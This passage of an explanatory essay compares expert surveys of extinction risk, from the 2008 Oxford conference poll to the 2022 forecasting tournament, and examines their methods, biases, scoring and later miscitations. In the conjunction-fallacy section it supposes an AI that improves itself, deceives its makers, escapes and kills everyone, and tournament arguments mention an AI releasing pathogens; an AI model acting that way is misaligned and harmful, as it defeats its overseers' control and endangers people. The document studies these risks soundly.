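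- **Superintelligent AI against HLMI.** A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person might never become much cleverer than that, and would then be less able to kill everyone.
- **A free number against a share of 100%.** In 2008 a respondent could write 0.01% and move on. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to spread 100% over five boxes, and somebody with no idea would naturally put 20% in each. The Thessaloniki group's means, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 17, 24, 23, 17 and 18%. Strong opinions that cancel out would produce the same row of numbers, so this is only a suspicion.

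The first three differences would make Müller and Bostrom's figure higher than the Oxford one even if the two groups held identical beliefs. The fourth would make it lower, and the fifth probably higher. No published result gives the size of each effect, so we can't tell from the gap between 5% and 18% which group was more worried.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the organisers measured such effects by randomly giving each person one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe harm. The median answer to each version, including one with a limit of a hundred years, was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This suggests that a deadline changes answers less than it logically should, perhaps because people choose the same round numbers either way. But these answers came from different people more than ten years after the early surveys, and they do not make the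 early questions equivalent.

### The Watson question

On the 2011 form, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the two best human champions of Jeopardy, an American television quiz full of puns and general knowledge. The answers ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5% and a mean of about 60%. Watson won the match, which was played within weeks of the survey, on 14–16 February.

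Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, and respondents from general academia and business were the most confident, at 70%. The differences were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the people who worked on AI predicted the result better than the others.

The median respondent correctly thought Watson more likely than not to win, but a single success is very weak evidence of skill. If we had thought before the match that the group was equally likely to know something, so that the correct chance was 64.5%, or to know nothing, so that it was 50%, then Watson's win should raise our probability that the group knew something from 50% to about 56%. We would need dozens of such questions to learn much about the group's judgement.

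The respondents also had some evidence about Watson, which had already played training matches against people. One respondent mistook these for the real match, which was still a month away, and wrote that Watson had won. No comparable trial has been held for the survey's other questions.

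## How far guesses of this kind can be trusted

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) used a list of conditions from the psychologist James Shanteau to explain why people learn to predict some things well and others hardly at all. Experts tend to do better when they get feedback on their answers, when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, and when they can break the problem into parts. Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of when AI would reach human level and found that experts' dates were much like non-experts'. We can check the 2008 question about AI and extinction against the same three conditions.

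### Feedback, repetition and parts

The Oxford respondents will never get the feedback on their extinction estimates that a weather forecaster gets on hers. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out within a day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts she can see whether it rained on about 70% of those days.

Some researchers try to make up for this by first testing experts on questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. Roger Cooke's "classical" method then gives those who do best more weight in the average. Beard and colleagues report that this has beaten simple averaging in multiple studies. They doubt that it suits extinction, because there is no obvious way to tell how skill at short-term prediction relates to skill at predicting over a century. The 2011 question about Watson was a test of this kind, but one question is too few to weight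 experts by.

Respondents to the 2008 survey had many more past cases to draw on for some risks than for others. Many wars have killed a million people, so the 98% estimate for another one before 2100 rests on long experience. Natural pandemics have killed millions several times. No one has ever seen a superintelligent machine, and the extinction estimates for every risk had to be made without any past case of human extinction.

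Respondents could have met the third condition, at least partly. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum did so for AI in 2016 with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that would have to happen first. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes the tree as leading to six conditions that must all hold before a catastrophe with superintelligent AI can occur. The 2008 form did not even separate the arrival of the machine from what it would do.

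Breaking the problem into conditions shows where people disagree, but it does not remove the guesswork. Suppose someone gives each of six conditions a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all six is then 4.7%, close to the 2008 median. At 50% each the result is 1.6%, and at 70% it is 11.8%. Few people could say whether they think such a condition is nearer 50% or 70% likely, yet the difference changes the total more than sevenfold. The breakdown also leaves out any route to disaster that its builders did not think of.

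### What comes easily to mind

Sandberg and Bostrom named the availability heuristic among the biases that had probably affected their results. This is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just watched a report on a plane crash may feel that flying is dangerous, though the report barely changes the evidence about how safe flying is.

They did not say which way availability bias pushed their figures, and for AI it could go either way. Nobody could remember a real AI disaster, which would make one seem unlikely. But most people had seen films about machines that turn on their makers, and the conference included a vivid talk on the subject. People could remember real wars, yet AI still ranked above war as an extinction risk. If availability bias affected the order, it must have worked through stories and arguments rather than remembered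 events.

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* about errors of this sort, because he thought psychologists' findings were highly relevant to people who assess such risks. One of these errors is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. For example, a story in which an AI improves itself, deceives its makers, escapes and kills everyone can be more convincing than the claim that an AI will escape. But the story cannot be more probable than that claim, because it is true only if an AI escapes.

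### Seven methods and nine criteria

A quick poll is only one way to estimate the chance of extinction. *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) argued that no existing estimate used a rigorous method suited to the task, and compared seven methods.

| Method | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Simple elicitation | Thinks about the evidence and states a probability |
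| Whole evidence Bayesian | Splits extinction into threats that do not overlap, estimates each and combines them |
| Evidential reasoning | States how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and may leave the rest undecided |
| Bayesian network | Draws a diagram of causes and estimates each event's chance given the events that lead to it |
| Influence modelling | Builds a simple causal model of extinction and searches existing knowledge for whatever affects its parts |
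| Simple elicitation with scenarios | Imagines ways for humanity to die out, then judges what share of possible futures they make up |
| Possible-worlds modelling | Uses a computer to combine the risks along many paths into the future |

The Oxford survey used simple elicitation, asking each respondent to estimate each risk. It slightly resembles the whole evidence method because it divided extinction by cause, but that method needs threats that do not overlap, and the survey asked about both nuclear wars and all wars.

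Tonn and Stiefel used nine criteria to judge methods of estimating the probability of human extinction. Two are the effort required of the people who give the probabilities and of those who run the exercise. Others are whether the method can model human extinction at all, whether it can use scientific estimates of the events that contribute to extinction, how transparent it is, whether academics would accept it, whether policymakers would find the results credible and useful, and how easily non-experts could follow it. The last is how accurate the method has been in other contexts, which is the only criterion that measures whether it gives right answers, though not about extinction.

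By these criteria the 2008 survey did well on effort, since each person wrote down about 25 numbers, and badly on transparency, since Sandberg and Bostrom published no respondent's reasons. Tonn and Stiefel did not rank the methods overall. They recommended showing the results of all of them to a panel of experts, who would then make their own overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend very different perspectives, could add bias, and would cost more, which might put researchers off doing the work at all.

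### How Beard, Rowe and Fox rated surveys

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use it, and utility is how much its results help with decisions. Five of the ten methods show how surveys compare with the alternatives.

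| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Survey weighted by past accuracy or similar | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as the Delphi method | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

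These ratings are themselves informal judgements. In their earlier working paper, Rowe and Beard rated averaged surveys high for how easily people could communicate and use the results. In the published review, which has broader criteria, surveys score low for utility.

Almost half of the sources in the review by Beard and colleagues, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. The 2008 survey accounts for five of the review's numbered entries. The reviewers classed it as an averaged survey and credited Sandberg and Bostrom with admitting its limits. The reviewers worried mainly that people often fill in such surveys at conferences, where others can influence their answers.

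Averaging guesses helps only under certain conditions. Suppose 13 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 77% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. And if all 13 took their view from the same talk, their majority is little more reliable than one person's answer. The organisers of a poll on extinction can't tell which of these cases applies.

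Discussing the question with experts can change their estimates a lot. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim interviewed infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could happen. He pointed out that other natural events could have catastrophic effects and challenged them to say why a disease couldn't. Then he asked what properties such a disease would need. The experts eventually gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still thought such a disease impossible, but now had a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop it. A conference form like Oxford's would have collected only their first reaction, which might have been a zero or a blank.

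### Quality against ease

Baum replied to the review in 2020, and his institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a summary of his reply titled *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. Beard and colleagues had set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, while others set it at extinction. An estimate for nuclear war therefore needs two parts, the chance of the war and the chance that it is severe enough to meet the threshold.

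He also noticed that the methods that scored best in their ratings were the hardest to use. The table above mostly fits this pattern, although the weighted survey scores low for both ease and quality. Baum also questioned how often anyone needs the number. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is 0.03% or 3%. Locking up enriched uranium is close to such an action, so several Oxford respondents' advice about it hardly depends on their estimates for nuclear terrorism.

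Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, but said that researchers could easily improve both. The 2008 survey supports them. Sandberg and Bostrom could have stated the number of respondents, printed the form and added a "don't know" box with almost no extra effort. Asking each person for a range and a sentence of reasons would have taken a few more minutes, and would have shown whether those who wrote 5% for AI were fairly confident or had simply picked a small round number.

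### When the argument may be wrong

The smallest figures in the survey have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in full the argument that they brought to the conference, that a calculated risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Their formula adds the chance of catastrophe if that reasoning is wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

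Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. Suppose a scientist calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

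Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common mistakes are. One analysis of a medical database suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

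An estimate from influenza research shows the problem. Ron Fouchier argued in 2015 that a laboratory infection that spread to others would happen far less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. His figure depends on guesses about how much each safety measure helps, and the chance that one of those guesses is badly wrong is surely much greater than the risk he calculated.

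The two lowest median estimates of extinction risk in the 2008 survey are 0.03% for nuclear terrorism and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. Both are smaller than the 0.1–1% chance that a paper contains a serious flaw, so they are suspect by this standard. How much they should rise depends on the chance of extinction if the reasons for thinking it unlikely are wrong. Nobody knows that chance, so the table below uses an assumed 5% for every risk.

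| Risk | Published median | If there is a 1% chance of error | If there is a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.53% |

The ranking stays the same, but with a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, AI is only about nine times as likely as nuclear terrorism to cause extinction, down from more than 160 times. If extinction would be very unlikely even when the reasoning is wrong, say 0.1%, a 1% chance of error adds only 0.001 percentage points and barely changes the published figures.

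The argument may apply less strongly here, because a person's guess, unlike a calculation, can include the chance that it is mistaken. Someone who wrote 0.05% may first have thought of 0.001% and then raised it to allow for being wrong, particularly if they had heard the talk. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how people reached their numbers, so we cannot tell whether adding a correction would count the same doubt twice.

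Doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate, just as it raises a very low one. A respondent who found Yudkowsky's case convincing might estimate a 90% probability that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. If she gives that reasoning only an even chance of being right, and thinks the risk is 2% if it is wrong, her estimate should fall to 46%.

### The case for a rough figure

Someone has to decide what to study and fund, even if nobody puts a number on the risks. An informed guess may be better than the unspoken guess that a government makes when it spends nothing. Careful calculations also don't always agree more closely than guesses. Fouchier, replying to Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, used the same simple model of laboratory accidents as they did, but according to Beard and colleagues, the two results differ by a factor of more than ten million. The highest Oxford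 median for extinction is less than 200 times the lowest.

Rowe and Beard describe three uses for such estimates. Predicting an event, or weighing the costs and benefits of preventing it, requires an accurate probability. Setting priorities may only require knowing which of two risks is more likely, and getting different groups to work together may only require a figure that everyone can accept for the time being. The 2008 survey is better suited to the last two uses than to prediction.

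The first use requires much more accurate guesses, as a simple calculation shows. If a billion-dollar programme reduced the risk of extinction by AI by a hundredth of its size, and that risk were 5%, it would save about 3.4 million lives on average, counting the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, at roughly $300 each. If the risk were 0.05%, each life would cost about $30,000. Both might be good value, but a government comparing the programme with vaccines would want to know which figure is right.

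The ranking may be reliable even if the estimates are not, but not if an error affects some risks more than others. The selection of respondents, the blank answers and the timing of the talks may all have moved AI up the ranking.

Rowe and Beard suggest treating such estimates only as a general guide to risks that may differ by factors of ten or more. By that standard, the survey's estimates are too imprecise to rank all eight risks. Nanotechnology weapons, AI, all wars, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars lie between 1% and 5%, too close together to rank. Nanotechnology accidents, at 0.5%, are below most of these, and natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism are far below. This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the claim that AI came first.

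Rowe and Beard also warn that a wrong or overconfident number can do more harm than no number, especially when it repeats an existing bias or has wider effects. A single figure such as 5% is easier to repeat than a plot showing the spread of answers, and Beard and colleagues suspect that readers respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to a large survey that reports its uncertainty.

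### What happened to the figures in copying

The 19% estimate for overall risk has been quoted most widely. A forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, attributes it to a "casual" survey of various risks and says that "taken together" they give a 19% chance by 2100. The 19% was the median answer to a separate question, though the post's wording suggests a total of the estimates for individual risks, which combine to about 16%. The post also quotes a 2018 Vox article that put the chance of extinction this century at "5 to 19 percent", and the post's writer could not tell where the 5% came from. It may be the 2008 median for AI or for nanotechnology weapons. If so, the article presented the risk from one cause as a low estimate of the risk from all causes.

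The same post places the 19% beside 9.5% from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century, to decide how much weight to give future generations. He did not offer it as a forecast. Rowe and Beard list it as a 10% probability of extinction by the end of the century, though they explain why Stern chose it. Aird leaves it out of his database because it was never meant as an estimate.

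One copy of Aird's database has columns that convert every estimate to a chance per century. The 19% becomes 20.47%, which is more precise than a guess from a handful of people can support. The conversion also spreads the risk evenly over the years, which makes little sense for technologies that did not exist in 2008. Another column gives each estimate a "subjective quality weighting". The 2008 survey gets 10, the forecasting website Metaculus gets 3 and every other weighted estimate gets 1. Rowe and Beard counted 96 participants in the Metaculus question in February 2018, with a median of 1%. The survey had perhaps 13 respondents, but it gets more than three times the weight of Metaculus and more than half of the total weight of the estimates that the sheet converts.

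The survey has also been cited as evidence for things it did not measure. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote *Global Challenges*, a report on twelve risks to civilisation. They gave unknown risks a 0.1% chance over 100 years of causing "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse without recovery. Rowe and Beard found that the only source listed for this estimate was the 2008 survey, which did not include unknown risks. For nanotechnology, Pamlin and Armstrong cited the survey among other sources and gave 0.01%. The survey's median for nanotechnology weapons was 500 times higher, although it covered only extinction.

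Their references give the survey's title as "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3". The extra "civil wars 98.3" probably comes from the survey's table, where the first figures in the row for wars, "including civil wars", are 98% and 30%. Software that builds references automatically could easily have mistaken this text for a journal's name and number.

People copying an estimate can also misstate the question behind it. Rowe and Beard describe the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey as a chance of extinction, although the question was about existential catastrophe. Their working paper correctly gives 2100 as the deadline for the 2008 estimate on AI. Aird found that deadline missing from the appendix of the published review, which Rowe and Beard wrote with a third author, so it seems to have been lost between the two versions.

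An online bibliography's entry for Cotton-Barratt (2016), *Global catastrophic risks 2016*, uses the opening lines of the 2008 report as its abstract. A reader who relied on that entry would think the Oxford participants' guesses were the main results of the 2016 report.

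## The 2022 tournament that ranked the same risks

Around 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what large groups of people thought about long-term risks to humanity, and couldn't find one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he had found a survey from a conference where people "had really quickly written down their forecasts". He didn't name the conference, but his description fits the one at Oxford.

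Their own attempt was the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group they help lead, held from June to October 2022. The team spent about six months defining the questions. The tournament's report is about 800 pages long, compared with five pages for the 2008 report.

### Who took part

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, swaps these numbers, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the question on AI catastrophe, which is impossible if only 80 took part. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, also gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and reports that all 89 superforecasters filled in a survey before the tournament.

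The superforecasters had earned that label in a 2015 study or placed near the top of later short-term tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. The organisers recruited experts through advertisements and by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Recruiting through these last organisations raised the same problem as at Oxford, because many of the experts may already have been worried about human extinction. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where that worry is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quotes those shares from the tournament report in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

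The tournament counted about 30 people as AI experts, but it is hard to say how much most of them knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, so other teams may have included machine-learning researchers. Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's account at length on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

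The other groups of specialists were smaller. Karger put the number of nuclear experts at "10ish". The 14 experts on biological risk included eight graduate students, and only seven of the 14 answered the final survey. Williams warns against treating them as representative of their field.

### Four stages

Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, where they compared forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. The tournament had four stages, and forecasters could revise their numbers as they went.

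Participants answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in two separate surveys, one before the tournament and one after it. They gave no reasons for their answers because the institute's funders feared that a written debate about how a germ could kill everyone might help somebody make one. The pathogen figures below come from the later survey.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

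The organisers could score forecasts for 2024 by waiting for the outcome. This wouldn't work for 2100, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize for predicting survival would come 78 years later. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those whose predictions were closest to the groups' actual answers got the highest scores.

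Suppose the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 0.4% and the experts' median is 3%. Someone who predicted medians of 0.5% and 2% scores well, and someone who predicted 5% and 10% scores badly. The organisers can calculate these scores as soon as the tournament ends. They hope that careful people who know the arguments will reach similar conclusions, so that anyone trying to predict those conclusions has to study the arguments too. The organisers also gave prizes for well-reasoned explanations.

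The method directly measures knowledge of other people. Hadshar reports some evidence that those who do well on this measure also do well at short-range forecasting, but it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts over decades. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, and that alone might explain their advantage.

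People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, against 3% for all the AI experts. The 16 best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. If reciprocal scoring picks out good forecasters, this is a reason to prefer the lower figures. But it may instead pick out people with ordinary opinions, since somebody with an unusual view of a risk could find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks.

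### Definitions and results

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or about 800 million people in 2022. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a disaster with a few thousand survivors also counted.

Both thresholds are hard to reach. Alexander points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. As for extinction, people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the first blasts of a nuclear war and probably the winter after it. Even the worst pandemic might miss an island or an uncontacted tribe.

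The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, made in 2022.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | about 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

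The 8% is a calculation from the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). Its writer reports that the experts thought an AI catastrophe was 50% more likely than a nuclear one. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe not caused by humans was 0.09%. The superforecasters gave 0.05% for such a catastrophe and 0.0043% for extinction from non-human causes.

Putting those medians in order gives four rankings:

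- Experts on catastrophe: AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens, causes without human involvement.
- Superforecasters on catastrophe: nuclear weapons, AI, natural pathogens, engineered pathogens, causes without human involvement.
- Experts on extinction: AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, natural pathogens.
- Superforecasters on extinction: AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, causes without human involvement, natural pathogens.

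The two groups agreed that AI was the most likely cause of extinction but disagreed about whether it was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

In the experts' columns, AI specialists rated AI, nuclear specialists rated nuclear weapons, and biologists and health researchers rated pathogens, while the figures for any cause pool all the experts. If AI specialists were generally more worried people than nuclear specialists, AI would rank above nuclear weapons even if nobody who had studied both thought it more dangerous. The superforecasters' ranking is less affected by this problem, because largely the same people rated every cause.

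The order of second and third place in the experts' extinction ranking is especially uncertain. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. But the biorisk experts' median for engineered pathogens was 1%, higher than the nuclear specialists' median of 0.55% for nuclear weapons. The first figure comes from seven people and the second from perhaps ten, so the difference is weak evidence for either order.

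The AI figures are sometimes misquoted. Later in the same interview, Karger gave the estimates of AI extinction risk from memory as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the totals for extinction from all causes.

The institute says the groups differed most on AI in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap was widest for extinction by engineered pathogens, which the experts thought a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. The ratio was about eight for AI and about seven for nuclear weapons.

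### The order depends on the deadline

The superforecasters' extinction ranking for 2100 doesn't hold for 2030.

| Cause of extinction, superforecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Causes without human involvement | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters gave AI the lowest probability of the three risks for 2030, at one in a million, and the highest for 2050. Their estimate for AI is 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, while their estimate for nuclear weapons is 74 times as high. They evidently saw nuclear weapons as a present danger and AI as a future one.

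Very small estimates like these may depend heavily on the format people are asked to use. The institute also surveyed the public. According to a commenter on its announcement, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled opinions and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates a thousandfold.

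Participants' choices about how to spend money and time give another ranking of the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. They also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was spending money on catastrophic risks. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI had too little funding in 2022 but should still get less than nuclear risk overall.

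### What the teams argued about

The teams' written reasons on AI dealt mainly with whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly kill nearly everyone. Those who gave low estimates argued that new breakthroughs might be needed, that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record, and that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically. They reasoned that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them.

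Those who gave higher estimates replied that progress had been faster than forecasters predicted, that an AI able to improve itself could find methods that don't exist yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. They listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the means it could use, so the 2008 problem of how to sort overlapping risks returned. Williams suggests that the experts' high figure for engineered pathogens may include germs that an AI releases on purpose.

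Most of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about what human-level AI would do rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had given 0.225% without that assumption and gave 1% with it, while the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

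From historical records, the teams found that diseases had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years at a rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of another such event by 2100. Most forecasters lowered this estimate because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. For a natural pathogen, the superforecasters came down to about 3.6% and the biorisk experts to about 8%. The two groups differed by a factor of two on this question, which has centuries of records behind it, compared with a factor of eight on extinction by AI.

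### Four months of debate

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores.

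Some participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the effort too thinly over 59 questions, and he would have concentrated on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, waited what seemed like more than a week for replies, and by then had forgotten his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames.

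Participants never debated the pathogen estimates in the main tournament, but the superforecasters still cut their estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens about tenfold between the first survey and the last. The biorisk experts raised theirs slightly, but half of them had left by then, so the rise may only reflect who stayed.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also gave high estimates, on average, for the other risks, including pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the groups differ partly in how fragile they think the world is, and months of argument about AI would be unlikely to change that.

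### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions were known (a total that presumably includes each date as a separate question). Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

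Both groups were wrong about AI in the same direction. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
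| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four AI questions but worse on green technology. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So the overall tie hides a real difference on AI, the subject that matters most for the ranking. If we treat each median as one person's forecast, and start by assuming the two groups were equally likely to be right about the pace of AI, the Olympiad result alone should move us to odds of nearly four to one in favour of the experts.

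A person who correctly predicts the pace of AI can still be wrong about extinction, since someone can expect machines to win mathematics medals early and also expect them to be harmless. The survey answers suggest that a typical superforecaster who became certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI to about 1%, still below the AI experts' 3%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their estimates. Metaculus users reacted more strongly. Alexander found that their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later.

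The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how worried participants were about any of the risks by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and "no change" is an excellent forecast for such questions. It would also be correct about extinction every year until an extinction happened.

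More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Later studies of single risks

Two of the institute's later studies each covered a single risk, so neither ranks AI against the others. In the first, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger said that by the end they understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement, but the best one they found was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

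The deadline mattered here too, because the sceptics seemed unconcerned about AI this century but were fairly concerned about later ones. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI better than people at nearly all economically important mental work would exist by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, and also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.

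The second study, summarised on Longterm Wiki, dealt with biology and included 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models passed certain milestones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on the models would bring the risk almost back to 0.3%. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was thousands of times higher than 100,000 deaths.

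## Setting the 2008 and 2022 rankings side by side

The Oxford respondents and the tournament participants both estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and both reports give medians, so the two rankings are easier to compare than any of the AI-only surveys. The questions still differ in several ways.

Adjusting for differences in definition and time period changes the comparison only slightly. Sandberg and Bostrom left extinction undefined, while the tournament's organisers counted any fall below 5,000 people, which is slightly easier to reach than the death of everyone. The 2008 survey covered 92 years and the tournament 78. If the 2008 respondents had spread their 5% for AI evenly over the years, the risk for the last 78 would be about 4.3%.

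Both sets of medians from the 2022 tournament are worth comparing with the 2008 ranking, because the two groups that produced them have been about equally accurate so far. The experts' figure for each risk comes only from specialists in that risk, whereas in 2008 every respondent could rate every risk.

### Which lines match

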